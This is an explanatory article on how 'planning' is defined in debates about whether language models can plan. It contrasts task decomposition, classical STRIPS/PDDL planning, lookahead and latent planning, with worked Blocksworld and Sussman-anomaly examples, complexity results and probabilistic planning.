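# What "planning" means in debates about language models

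## What are people disagreeing about when they ask whether language models can plan?

Planning means working out what to do before doing it. For decades, researchers in one branch of artificial intelligence have written programs that plan deliveries, lift movements and factory work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead learn to predict text. Whether they can also plan has been in dispute since 2022, when researchers at Arizona State University tested GPT-3 on standard planning problems and it did poorly. The answers have changed as the models have changed, and they also depend on which of at least four meanings of "planning" a person has in mind.

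Suppose a couple asks a chatbot to organise their wedding in June for eighty guests on a budget of £15,000. The chatbot could list subtasks, such as booking a venue, hiring a caterer, sending invitations and finding a photographer. Most people would call that list a wedding plan, though it would look much the same for any couple.

The model could instead produce a sequence of steps certain to work for this couple, given their current bank balance and calendar. That is harder because one step can interfere with another. If the band wants a deposit in December and the venue wants one in January, paying the band may leave too little for the venue, and the plan would then fail even if each step looked sensible.

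Or the chatbot could predict the consequences of different options before choosing one. If the event were in a garden, rain would mean hiring a tent, which would use up the money for the band. A hall costs more, but rain wouldn't affect the event. After following both options a few steps ahead, the chatbot recommends the hall.

The last possibility is easy to overlook because it happens during the writing itself. Say the couple wants the invitation in verse and the first line ends in "June". It is easier to write a good second line if the writer chooses "tune" first and then picks words that lead up to it. Someone reading the finished invitation couldn't tell whether the writer had done this.

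### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is typically a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. This loop has no separate stage for planning, so any planning has to occur inside the computation for each token or in the text the model writes.

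A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A trace can be thousands of tokens long and may contain false starts, corrections and comparisons between options. It looks like a record of deliberation, so it is tempting to treat it as evidence about planning. Several companies show outsiders only a summary of the trace.

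An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it calls tools, sees the results and acts again. A plain language model asked to organise the wedding can only describe the bookings. An agent with access to email and a payment card could try to book the venue, learn that it is full, and write to another. A mistake in an agent's plan does more harm, because the agent may have paid the band before anyone notices a problem with the venue.

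### Two verdicts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan* that large language models (LLMs) cannot plan by themselves. They reported that only about 12% of the plans written by GPT-4, the best model in their main tests, could be carried out and reached the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In the paper's 2026 revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning problems, while the strongest conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234.

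Both groups use the word in the same sense, for a sequence of steps that a computer can check and that leads from a given starting point to a given goal. The main change was in the models. Corrêa and colleagues also ran older systems on the 360 problems, which were harder than the usual tests of language models. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, while GPT-5 solved 205. Statements about "language models" from early 2024 refer to systems that behave very differently from those of 2026.

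Still, better scores do not remove the whole disagreement, because some people also care how a model reaches its plan. In an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, the planning researcher who led the 2024 paper, wrote that the question was whether models actually reason their way to correct answers, not whether they could produce them from memory and pattern-finding. He saw no compelling sign of planning "as it is normally understood". Corrêa and colleagues, however, think the question of whether language models can plan "is settling" and would rather ask what to build with models that can. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, complain that both camps have argued mostly from outcomes, such as benchmark failures on one side and success in programming, mathematics and games on the other,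 without examining the reasoning that produced them.

### One word in several literatures

Outside this particular exchange the word does shift. Researchers who build agents often use it loosely. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, a survey of methods, give the general formula

$$p = (a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_t) = \mathrm{plan}(E, g; \Theta, \mathcal{P}),$$

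where $E$ is the environment, $g$ the goal, $\Theta$ the numbers inside the model and $\mathcal{P}$ the prompt, meaning the text given to it. The result, $p$, is a sequence of actions. Nothing in the formula requires those actions to be possible, or to reach $g$.

The survey lists chain-of-thought prompting, which in its simplest form means adding "Let's think step by step" to a request, as a planning method. Kambhampati and colleagues found it largely ineffective at getting models to produce plans that work. Both can be right, because a model may break a problem into steps, as the survey requires, and still get the steps wrong.

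A later survey, *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), divides planning ability into splitting up tasks and improving through feedback. The loose and strict usages can even appear within a page of each other. *PLANET* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a guide to tests of planning, first describes planning as breaking high-level goals into actionable steps, then as constructing a sequence of actions from an initial state to a goal state. Its catalogue therefore includes both everyday tasks that call for a sensible breakdown and block-stacking puzzles where one illegal move makes the whole answer wrong, so an average score across them would be hard to interpret.

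### Four senses, and the evidence for each

Writing the couple's checklist is *task decomposition*, which means splitting a task into smaller subtasks, with or without checking that they fit together. The evidence is the list itself, which a reader can compare with an experienced organiser's to see what is missing. But a good list may show only general knowledge of weddings and no work on this one. Kambhampati and colleagues, who also use the wedding example, argue that solving a planning problem takes both knowledge of the relevant actions, including what each requires and changes, and the ability to assemble that knowledge into steps that do not undo one another. They think many papers found the knowledge in language models and mistook it for the ability to assemble it, which is easy to do when nobody intends to carry out the "wedding plans".

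*Classical planning* means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known initial state to a goal, when every action's effect is known and certain. Planning a real wedding fits this definition only roughly, since caterers can cancel. Where the assumptions do hold, a program can check each step, and the natural evidence that a model can plan in this sense is the share of new problems on which its plan passes. A pass shows that the plan works but not how the model produced it, since a model that remembered the solution from training would also pass. Passing many times doesn't guarantee that the next plan will pass either. Corrêa and colleagues check every plan with a separate program because a language model offers no guarantee that its plans are valid or that it will find one whenever one exists.

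Comparing the garden with the hall is *lookahead*, which means considering the consequences of possible actions several steps ahead before choosing one. A good choice is weak evidence of lookahead, because habit also produces good choices. A reasoning trace in which the model works through the rain, the tent and the band is better evidence, but the model might have written all that and chosen the hall for some other reason. Chen and colleagues tested whether traces and choices were connected in four-in-a-row, a board game. They turned each trace into a tree of possible moves and replies, examined which parts of the tree best predicted the model's move, and deleted passages from traces to see whether the move changed. The moves depended mainly on the first step of each imagined line of play, even when the trace went deeper. Evidence for lookahead therefore needs to show both that the model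 represented later consequences and that they affected its choice.

A model that settles on "tune" before writing the line that ends in it is doing *latent planning*, so called because the plan appears nowhere in the text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with improvising one token at a time, and *What's the Plan?* calls it implicit planning. In the best-known example, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers concluded in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that it had candidate rhymes available in advance and wrote towards one of them. They had originally guessed that it wrote such lines without much forethought.

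*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives this sense its most exact definition. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept, and that representation must cause it both to produce the word more than one token later (forward planning) and to write a context that makes room for the word (backward planning). For example, a model continuing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" meets both conditions if it already represents "accountant" and that representation makes it write "an" instead of "a". In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", but this isn't backward planning, because it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

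To test for planning under this definition, researchers have to intervene on the model. Hanna and Ameisen ask them to suppress or strengthen its representation of a later word, then see whether that word and the words leading up to it change. Some researchers have relied on weaker evidence. They can often train a small program, called a probe, to read upcoming words from a model's internal activity, and they have taken success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Counting in twos needs no plan, but a probe could still predict the model's output far in advance.

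Success at planning in one sense implies little about the others. A model can meet the standard of classical planning by recalling the solution to a block-stacking puzzle, without any lookahead. Similarly, a model might plan a rhyme but be unable to break organizing a wedding into smaller tasks.

### Differences within a single sense

People who use "planning" in the same sense can still make stronger or weaker claims about it. The plan may cover the next phrase, the next paragraph or a whole document, and it may specify an exact word or only a vague theme. The model may weigh several options, such as five venues, or pursue only one. Later steps may also depend on earlier ones to different degrees, as when the venue's deposit depends on what the band has already received. The model may reason back from a requirement or follow a familiar template that happens to produce the right result. The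 plan may be in the written text or only in the model's internal activity, and the model may fix it once or work it out again at every step. The rhyme about the rabbit involves a specific word, several candidates and a horizon of one line. It is good evidence about planning in lines of verse, but very little evidence about whether a model starting a novel has already planned the last chapter.

Even classical planning, the most tightly defined of the four, may draw on more than one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave eleven small and mid-sized open models 1,040 questions of eight kinds, all about formal planning problems. Two underlying abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one did, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. The first is working out whether an action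 is possible now and what it would change. The second is working out which situations are reachable and which facts must become true on any route to the goal. The first improved with model size and longer reasoning traces, while the second hardly changed. Among these models, "better at planning" therefore mostly meant better at following individual steps. The study did not include the largest commercial models, so the split may not hold for them.

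## What is planning in the formal sense used in AI?

In classical planning, finding a plan resembles finding a route on a map, though the map is usually far too large to draw.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition. A planning task is

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle,$$

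where $S$ is the set of states (complete descriptions of how things might stand) and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $\gamma$ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. For some pairs it returns nothing, which means that the action is impossible in that state. The task starts in the initial state $s_0$, and $G$ is the set of goal states. There can be many of these, because a goal such as "the package is in London" leaves a great deal open.

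A plan is a finite sequence of actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$. Checking a plan means starting at $s_0$ and computing $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ for each action in turn. The plan is *executable* if $\gamma$ returns a state every time, and *valid* if it is executable and the last state $s_T$ belongs to $G$. A task is *unsolvable* if it has no valid plan. Proving this requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions, so a thousand failed attempts are not enough.

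### From STRIPS to PDDL

Nobody can write out $\gamma$ as a table except for small tasks, because thirty yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion states. The usual remedy goes back to *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which described the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program for working out how a robot should move about and rearrange objects.

An earlier program by Cordell Green found plans by proving theorems, but it needed explicit statements of everything an action left unchanged, such as that boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. In a technical note that preceded the article, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) avoided it by adopting the convention that an action's description lists only what changes and everything else stays the same. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen), an add list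 of facts that become true, and a delete list of facts that stop being true. When the robot leaves a place, the delete list removes its old position, and the description doesn't have to mention the boxes.

Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, write the rule compactly. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and

$$\gamma(s,a) = \big(s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)\big) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s,$$

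and undefined otherwise. The original STRIPS used a theorem prover to decide which facts held in a state. Later planners mostly did without one but kept the three-part description of actions.

*PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) set out a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that different groups' programs could work on the same problems in a planning competition. The notation was meant to express the "physics" of a domain, without advice about which actions to try. A domain file states the kinds of fact and the actions, and a separate task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The first version also allowed for hierarchical planning, in which abstract actions break down into simpler ones, but the 2000 competition dropped that feature. According to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the main planning conference, the 2002 version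 added numbers and actions that take time, and the 2006 version added preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty.

### Two blocks, worked in full

Blocksworld is a standard test domain in which a robot hand restacks blocks one at a time. The PDDL file *4 Op-blocks world*, from the 2000 competition, defines four actions for it. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

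| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
| put down x | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

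If block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the goal is to have B on A, four steps are enough.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | A on B, B on table, A clear, hand empty |
| 1 | unstack A from B | A on B, A clear, hand empty | holding A, B on table, B clear |
| 2 | put down A | holding A | A on table, B on table, A clear, B clear, hand empty |
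| 3 | pick up B | B clear, B on table, hand empty | holding B, A on table, A clear |
| 4 | stack B on A | holding B, A clear | B on A, A on table, B clear, hand empty |

Each step's preconditions appear in the state on the row above, and the last state contains "B on A", so the plan is valid.

A shorter plan, to pick up B and then stack it on A, fails at its first step, even though it names the right block to move and the right place to put it. Picking up B requires B to be clear, but in the initial state A is on top of it, so $\gamma$ returns no state in which to take the second step. A plan that stops after putting A down is executable, because both of its actions are possible, but it ends with the two blocks side by side instead of B on A.

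This task has nine relevant facts and so 512 conceivable combinations of them, but the actions can reach only the five states in the table, which lie in a line. Any valid plan has to travel the whole line, so four steps is the minimum. Longer valid plans exist. The hand could unstack A, stack it back on B, and then carry out the four steps, for a total of six. Planning researchers call the search for any valid plan *satisficing* planning and the search for a shortest one *optimal* planning. (When actions have different costs, the optimal plan is the cheapest.)

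If the goal were "A on B and B on A", the task would be unsolvable, because none of the five states satisfies it. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) made 100 unsolvable test problems in a similar way for *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, their study of OpenAI's o1 models. They added one more "x is on y" to the goals of solvable problems. Even when a goal doesn't contradict itself, achieving one half of it can undo the other, and this can happen with only three blocks.

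### How a planner finds a plan

With five states, a planner can look at all of them, but this quickly stops working as the number of states grows. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid plan as a path through a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are actions. In a given domain, the number of facts grows polynomially with the number of objects, but each additional fact doubles the number of conceivable states. So the planner never builds the whole graph. It starts from the initial state, works out which states it can reach with one action, and then decides which of them to pursue.

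The planner uses a heuristic, a quick estimate $h(s)$ of how many actions separate state $s$ from the goal. One very successful estimate comes from assuming that actions never delete facts. In this relaxed version of the task, "the hand is empty" remains true even after the hand picks up a block, and no action can undo what an earlier one achieved. The planner finds a plan for the relaxed task and uses its length as the estimate for the real one. Hoffmann and Nebel built their planner, FF, around this idea, and it outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition.

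In the two-block task, the relaxed plan is to unstack A from B, pick up B and stack B on A. The real plan has a fourth step, putting A down, which the relaxed plan can skip because the hand still counts as empty after lifting A. At the successive states of the real plan, the shortest relaxed plans have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps, while the true distances to the goal are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Unstacking A is the right first move, but it leaves the estimate at 3, so a search that accepted only immediate improvements would get stuck at the start. FF instead searches systematically outward from its current state until it finds a state with a lower estimate, here two actions away. It then commits to that state and repeats the process.

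The estimate has to be quick to compute because the planner needs one for every state it examines. Finding a shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case. FF therefore uses a reasonably short relaxed plan, which it can find quickly. An earlier planner, HSP, used the same relaxation more crudely, estimating the number of actions needed for each required fact separately and adding up the results. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example with two goals, each achieved by one action, where both actions need the same precondition and a third action supplies it. Three actions solve the task, but HSP estimated four because it counted the shared action twice.

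The relaxation can also reveal a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. *The Metric-FF Planning System* points out that if the relaxed task has no plan, the real task has none either, so the planner can discard that state. But a relaxed plan can exist even when no real plan does. The impossible goal "A on B and B on A" has a relaxed plan of three steps, because in the relaxed task A never stops being on B.

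### Soundness and completeness

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never returned a plan would be sound. FF's main search is sound because it only applies actions whose preconditions hold, but it isn't complete because it can commit to a state that turns out to be a dead end. When that happens, FF starts over with a slower search that is complete.

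An unreliable source of plans can become sound if its plans are checked by a validator, a program that automates the check done by hand in the table above. A language model paired with a validator, as in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, returns only valid plans. The pair is still not complete, because rejecting invalid plans doesn't ensure that the model will produce a valid one.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, criticise a family of methods that put a language model inside a search, where the model proposes the next states and judges whether they meet the goal. Each call to a model is slow, so the designers limited how deep and how wide the search could go. Katz and colleagues conclude that these methods lost both soundness and completeness. The methods are incomplete because the only valid plan may lie beyond the search limits, and unsound because the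 model may wrongly judge that an action is possible or that the goal holds.

A complete planner can also prove that a task is unsolvable. If it searches every reachable state without meeting the goal, no plan exists. But completeness does not guarantee that the planner will finish in a practical amount of time. Corrêa and colleagues gave each conventional planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and even the strongest left many problems unsolved.

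### Why planning is hard in general and often easy in particular

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, with no limit on time. "Complete" here means as hard as any problem in the class, and is unrelated to its meaning in "complete planner".

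The proof has two parts. The first shows that a modest amount of memory is enough, using a procedure that checks whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from state $s_1$ to state $s_2$. The procedure tries every possible state $s_3$ as a halfway point and, for each one, checks the two halves of the plan in the same way, with $N/2$ steps each. It keeps halving until only single steps remain. A task with $n$ facts has at most $2^n$ states, so a plan that never visits a state twice has fewer than $2^n$ steps, and about $n$ halvings are enough. The computer stores only one halfway point per level at a time and reuses the space for the next one it tries, so it needs little memory, although the running time is extremely long.

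For the other half, Bylander showed how to turn any computation with limited memory into a planning task. Each action stands for one move of a simple computer at one position in its memory, and the task has a plan exactly when the computation succeeds. A planner that was fast on every task would therefore provide a fast method for solving every problem in PSPACE, and computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

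Planning is difficult partly because even the shortest plan may be enormous. For example, thirty switches can work as a binary counter. Each switch has one action, which requires that switch to be off and every switch to its right to be on, and which flips all of them. These thirty actions describe the task completely, but getting from all off to all on takes $2^{30}-1$ steps, more than a billion. A planner would need a long time just to write the plan down.

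Simplifying the actions does little to make planning easier. Bylander's result still holds when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. Whether it holds for actions with one precondition and one effect was still an open question in February 2026, when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied it by computer in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They found that when a solvable problem has five facts, its shortest plan can take up to 29 steps, close to the conceivable maximum of 31. With six facts, it can take up to 39 steps out of a conceivable 63, which took about two weeks to prove on one processor core.

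All of this concerns a planner that must handle any domain. Planning within a single domain can be much easier. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, examined the ten domains of the 2002 and 2004 planning competitions. In five of them, a planner can quickly produce a valid plan by dealing with one part of the goal at a time, for example by delivering packages one after another. Finding a shortest plan in those five is NP-hard, because the planner must work out, for example, which deliveries can share a trip. In Blocksworld, too, a planner can find a valid plan quickly, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard.

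Other domains are as hard as planning in general. Helmert proved that Airport, where aircraft must taxi to their positions without getting too close together, is PSPACE-complete, and that some of its tasks need exponentially many moves. But *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, an account of the 2004 competition's domains, calls the layouts in that proof "more than unlikely" at a real airport, which typically has ample space for the few aircraft moving. We can therefore infer little about a particular test from the general theorem. We need to know the domain, how crowded its problems are, and whether any plan will do or only a shortest one.

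### Planning and scheduling

Everyday speech also uses "planning" for scheduling, which means assigning times and resources to a known set of activities. If the wedding couple know that they need a tasting, a dress fitting and a rehearsal, assigning these to their free Saturdays is scheduling. Working out that the band needs a rehearsal before it can learn the first dance is closer to planning, because the couple are also deciding which activities are needed.

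In a pure case from the 2004 competition, a mobile phone has to start several applications at once, and the modules that must run are already known. The task is to order the modules so that everything is ready as soon as possible. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* notes that finding a workable order is trivial, but finding a good one is hard.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that many language-model tests with "planning" in their titles actually test scheduling. Their three examples are a travel test in which the model fills a three- to seven-day itinerary from a database of flights and hotels; a set of trip, calendar and meeting problems; and graph colouring, in which the model must colour points so that no two connected points match. They say scheduling problems are easier because they are only NP-hard, while planning is PSPACE-complete.

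The distinction is useful, but although planning is harder than scheduling in general, a given scheduling test may well be harder than a given planning test. Graph colouring is NP-hard, for example, whereas finding some valid plan in Helmert's five domains takes polynomial time. Many real problems combine planning and scheduling, so PDDL gained durations and numbers, which let the competition's organisers write the telephone problem in it.

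### What the classical assumptions leave out

Classical planning assumes a fully stated goal, as well as a known initial state and actions whose effects are certain. Fitting a real problem to these assumptions can require simplifying it, as one domain in the 2004 competition shows. The domain came from electricity supply, where engineers open and close switches to restore power after a fault. In practice, the fault sensors and switches are unreliable, and breakdown costs matter. The organisers had to assume a fully known network and switches that always work, ignore the costs, and name in the goal each line that should get its power back.

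Software agents run into the same limits. Katz and colleagues take an example from AppWorld, a test in which agents operate apps by calling their functions. The precondition for a payment may depend on a response that the agent sees only after making a call, so a planner cannot know beforehand whether the precondition holds. If the instruction is to pay "all" friends, nobody can write the goal as a list of facts before finding out who the friends are. Goals can also be incomplete because people leave things out, as when a couple forget to mention that one guest cannot climb stairs.

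A *Markov decision process* models uncertainty about the effects of actions. It replaces $\gamma$ with probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and it assigns rewards or penalties to outcomes. The solution is a *policy*, a rule $\pi$ that assigns an action to every state that might arise, rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

Go back to the two blocks, and suppose that the hand fails one time in five whenever it tries to lift a block, leaving everything as it was. The four-step plan involves two lifts, so it works with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. If the first lift fails, the next instruction is to put down a block that the hand is not holding. A policy avoids this:

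- If A is on B, unstack A.
- If the hand is holding A, put it down.
- If both blocks are on the table, pick up B.
- If the hand is holding B, stack it on A.

After a failed lift the state has not changed, so the policy simply tries again, and it reaches the goal eventually with probability 1. To find the expected number of actions, let $V(s)$ be the smallest number needed on average from state $s$, with $V = 0$ at the goal. Then

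$$V(s) = \min_a \Big( 1 + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big).$$

Calculated backward from the goal, the expected number of actions remaining is 1 when the hand holds B, 2.25 when both blocks are on the table, 3.25 when the hand holds A, and 4.5 at the start. The hand's unreliability adds half an action on average.

A policy may need an entry for each of exponentially many states, which makes it harder to find than a plan. For domains with a compact description, *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* shows that deciding whether a suitable policy exists is EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Restricting the search to small plans lowers the complexity to PSPACE-complete if the plans may contain loops, like the "try again" above, and lowers it further if they may not.

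A Markov decision process still assumes that the state is visible after every action. A hand with no camera and no sense of touch could not tell whether it had lifted A, so the four rules would be useless to it. When facts are hidden, the system has to choose each action based on what it has done and observed so far. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define an agent this way, as a policy that maps the whole history of its calls and observations to its next call. They also separate calls that only inspect the world from calls that change it, since an agent unsure whether B is clear can look before it tries to pick it up.

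## When does splitting a task into subtasks count as planning?

People who build agents usually call it planning when a language model breaks a job into parts, whether or not anything checks that the parts fit together. In their 2024 survey, Huang and colleagues sort agent planning methods into five families. They put task decomposition first and write it as two steps:

$$g_0, g_1, \ldots, g_n = \mathrm{decompose}(E, g; \Theta, \mathcal{P}),$$

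$$p^i = (a^i_0, a^i_1, \ldots, a^i_m) = \text{sub-plan}(E, g_i; \Theta, \mathcal{P}).$$

The model splits the goal $g$ into subgoals, then writes a separate list of actions $p^i$ for each. Each list depends on its own subgoal and not on the others, and no later step joins the lists and checks that they don't interfere with each other. *Large Language Model Agent*, the 2025 survey that divides planning ability into decomposition and feedback, mentions only briefly that an agent has to integrate the results of its subtasks.

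*PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how subgoals can relate. In a sequential decomposition, each subgoal produces what the next one needs, as when a couple must choose a date before they can print invitations. In a parallel decomposition, the subgoals are alternatives, and achieving any one is enough. An asynchronous decomposition has separate branches, each with its own preconditions and effects, and all of them must succeed. The scheme has no category for two subgoals that are both necessary but interfere with each other, like the two deposits in the wedding example.

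### Splitting the task before acting or along the way

In some methods, the model writes out all the subtasks before doing any of them. Huang and colleagues' main example is HuggingGPT, a 2023 system in which a language model directs specialised models. If a user asks it to transcribe a recording and draw the scene described in the recording, the language model lists the subtasks, notes which depend on which, and picks a suitable model for each from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Plan-and-Solve, also from 2023, changes only the prompt. It replaces "Let's think step by step" with instructions to devise a plan and then carry it out. This improved results in mathematical and common-sense reasoning.

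Other methods alternate between splitting the task and acting. An agent using ReAct, a method from 2022, writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes the next thought. It never has a complete list of subtasks, because it chooses only the next one or two at a time.

Huang and colleagues see a trade-off between the two approaches. A complete list keeps the subtasks tied to the original request, but one wrong item can make the whole attempt fail unless some other mechanism corrects it. An interleaved agent can adjust to what it finds, but it may drift from the goal over a long task. Both approaches require extra computation, and a task with dozens of subtasks may exceed the amount of text the model can process at once.

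Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entangled Planning*, tried to get the benefits of both. Their system first draws a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. It then plans and carries out each subtask using only that subtask's description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and a record of its own actions so far. If a subtask goes wrong, the system replans only that subtask. After each batch of subtasks, it checks whether the results contradict the rest of the graph, and revises the unfinished subtasks if they do.

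The system used up to 82% fewer tokens than earlier methods. On TravelPlanner, a test in which a model must assemble a trip within a budget and other limits, it delivered an itinerary 97% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2. It met 32.5% of the traveller's individual hard constraints, compared with 15% for ReAct. But only 0.83% of its itineraries met every constraint, no better than two simpler methods. With the older GPT-4o, none did. A budget applies to the whole trip, so a subtask that covers only flights lacks the information needed to determine whether the hotel will still be affordable. This may partly explain why a method designed to keep subtasks separate did better on single constraints than on complete trips.

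### Three blocks that defeat the obvious split

The standard example of subgoals that interfere is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, who studied it in the early 1970s. Block C starts on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, and the obvious way to split the task is to treat these as two subgoals.

If the hand starts with "A on B", it unstacks C from A, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B. A is now on top of B, so to get B onto C, the hand has to undo "A on B" by unstacking A and putting it down, then pick up B and stack it on C. Two more actions put A back on B, for a total of ten.

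Starting with "B on C" is worse and takes fourteen actions. The hand stacks B on C in two actions, but A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. The hand must take B off C, put it down, move C to the table, and then put A on B. B is still on the table, so the hand has to take A off, put B on C, and put A back.

The best plan takes six.

| Step | Action | Preconditions to check | Subgoal it works towards |
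|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | A on B |
| 2 | put down C | holding C | A on B |
| 3 | pick up B | B clear, B on table, hand empty | B on C |
| 4 | stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C |
| 5 | pick up A | A clear, A on table, hand empty | A on B |
| 6 | stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B |

No plan can be shorter than six actions, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The hand starts work on "A on B", switches to "B on C" before finishing, and then returns to "A on B". Dyer's *CS 540 Lecture Notes* point out that a planner that completes one subgoal before starting the other cannot produce such a plan. The course notes *BLOCKS WORLD* derive the six-action plan from a ten-action one by removing the four middle actions, which only put A on B and take it off again.

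The harm done by splitting a task without checking the split depends partly on whether the resulting mistakes can be reversed. In Blocksworld, the hand can undo any move, so working on one subgoal at a time wastes moves but still reaches the goal. By contrast, the couple who pay the band first may not get their deposit back.

Researchers soon found ways around the problem. Korf (1985) writes in *Macro-Operators* that Sussman's own program, HACKER, first assumed that the subgoals were independent and then used debugging routines to repair the result. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) proposed leaving the order of the steps open instead of committing to one too early.

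Dyer's notes work through a later version of Sacerdoti's idea, in which the planner records what each step needs and which earlier step supplies it. The planner then finds and reorders steps that would destroy a condition before another step has used it. In the anomaly, B must be clear to be picked up, and stacking A on B would cover it, so B has to be picked up before A is stacked on it. C must be clear to be unstacked from A, and stacking B on C would cover it, so C has to come off A before B goes onto C. With only one hand, these two constraints leave only the order in the table.

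### When subgoals can safely be tackled one at a time

The easy case is when the subgoals are independent, meaning that no action taken for one changes a fact that another relies on. For a wedding, choosing the music for the first dance and ordering the cake are independent unless the budget is very tight.

A weaker condition is often sufficient. Korf calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if you can achieve them in some order without ever having to undo one you have already achieved. Putting on socks and shoes is an example, since you can put the socks on first and leave them on while you put on the shoes.

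Korf treats the blocks problem as a case of non-serializable subgoals, but that depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The six-action plan achieves "B on C" at step 4 and never undoes it, so a safe order does exist. However, the quickest way to get B onto C leaves C on top of A, and the hand then has to undo its work. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* defines a stricter property. Two subgoals are *trivially serializable*, relative to a given class of plans, if every plan in that class for one can be extended into a plan for both. The subgoals in the anomaly are not trivially serializable if the class includes the quick two-action plan for "B on C". A model that splits up a task and solves each part in the most direct way is in effect relying on its subgoals being trivially serializable.

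Korf also points out that the difficulty comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks. If the list is "C on the table", "B on C", and "A on B", a planner can achieve them in that order without undoing anything. The same method works for any stack, because the planner can always build from the bottom up. So a language model that produced this three-item list would have solved much of the problem, while one that produced the two-item list would mostly have restated it.

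For some problems, nobody has found a list of subtasks that can be completed one by one without undoing earlier ones. Every published method for solving Rubik's Cube that Korf knew of disturbed pieces that were already in place, at least temporarily. To test whether the number of correctly placed pieces indicated progress, he computed the fewest moves needed to solve each of the 3,674,160 possible states of the smaller 2×2×2 cube. The average was 8.76 moves. For almost every number of correct pieces, the average distance from the solution was within 10% of that figure, and states with nearly all pieces correct were further away than average. The number of completed subtasks can therefore be useless for measuring how close a task is to completion.

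One could always split the task of solving Rubik's Cube into subgoals of the form "get one move closer to the solution". These subgoals are serializable, but Korf says the only way to know whether a state satisfies one is a brute-force search. He instead wrote a program that learned macros, which are sequences of moves that disturb the finished pieces, put them all back, and place one more. With a table of macros, the program could solve the cube piece by piece. This decomposition worked because each macro preserved what earlier ones had achieved, and most of the effort went into finding the macros.

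### Decomposition with a check built in

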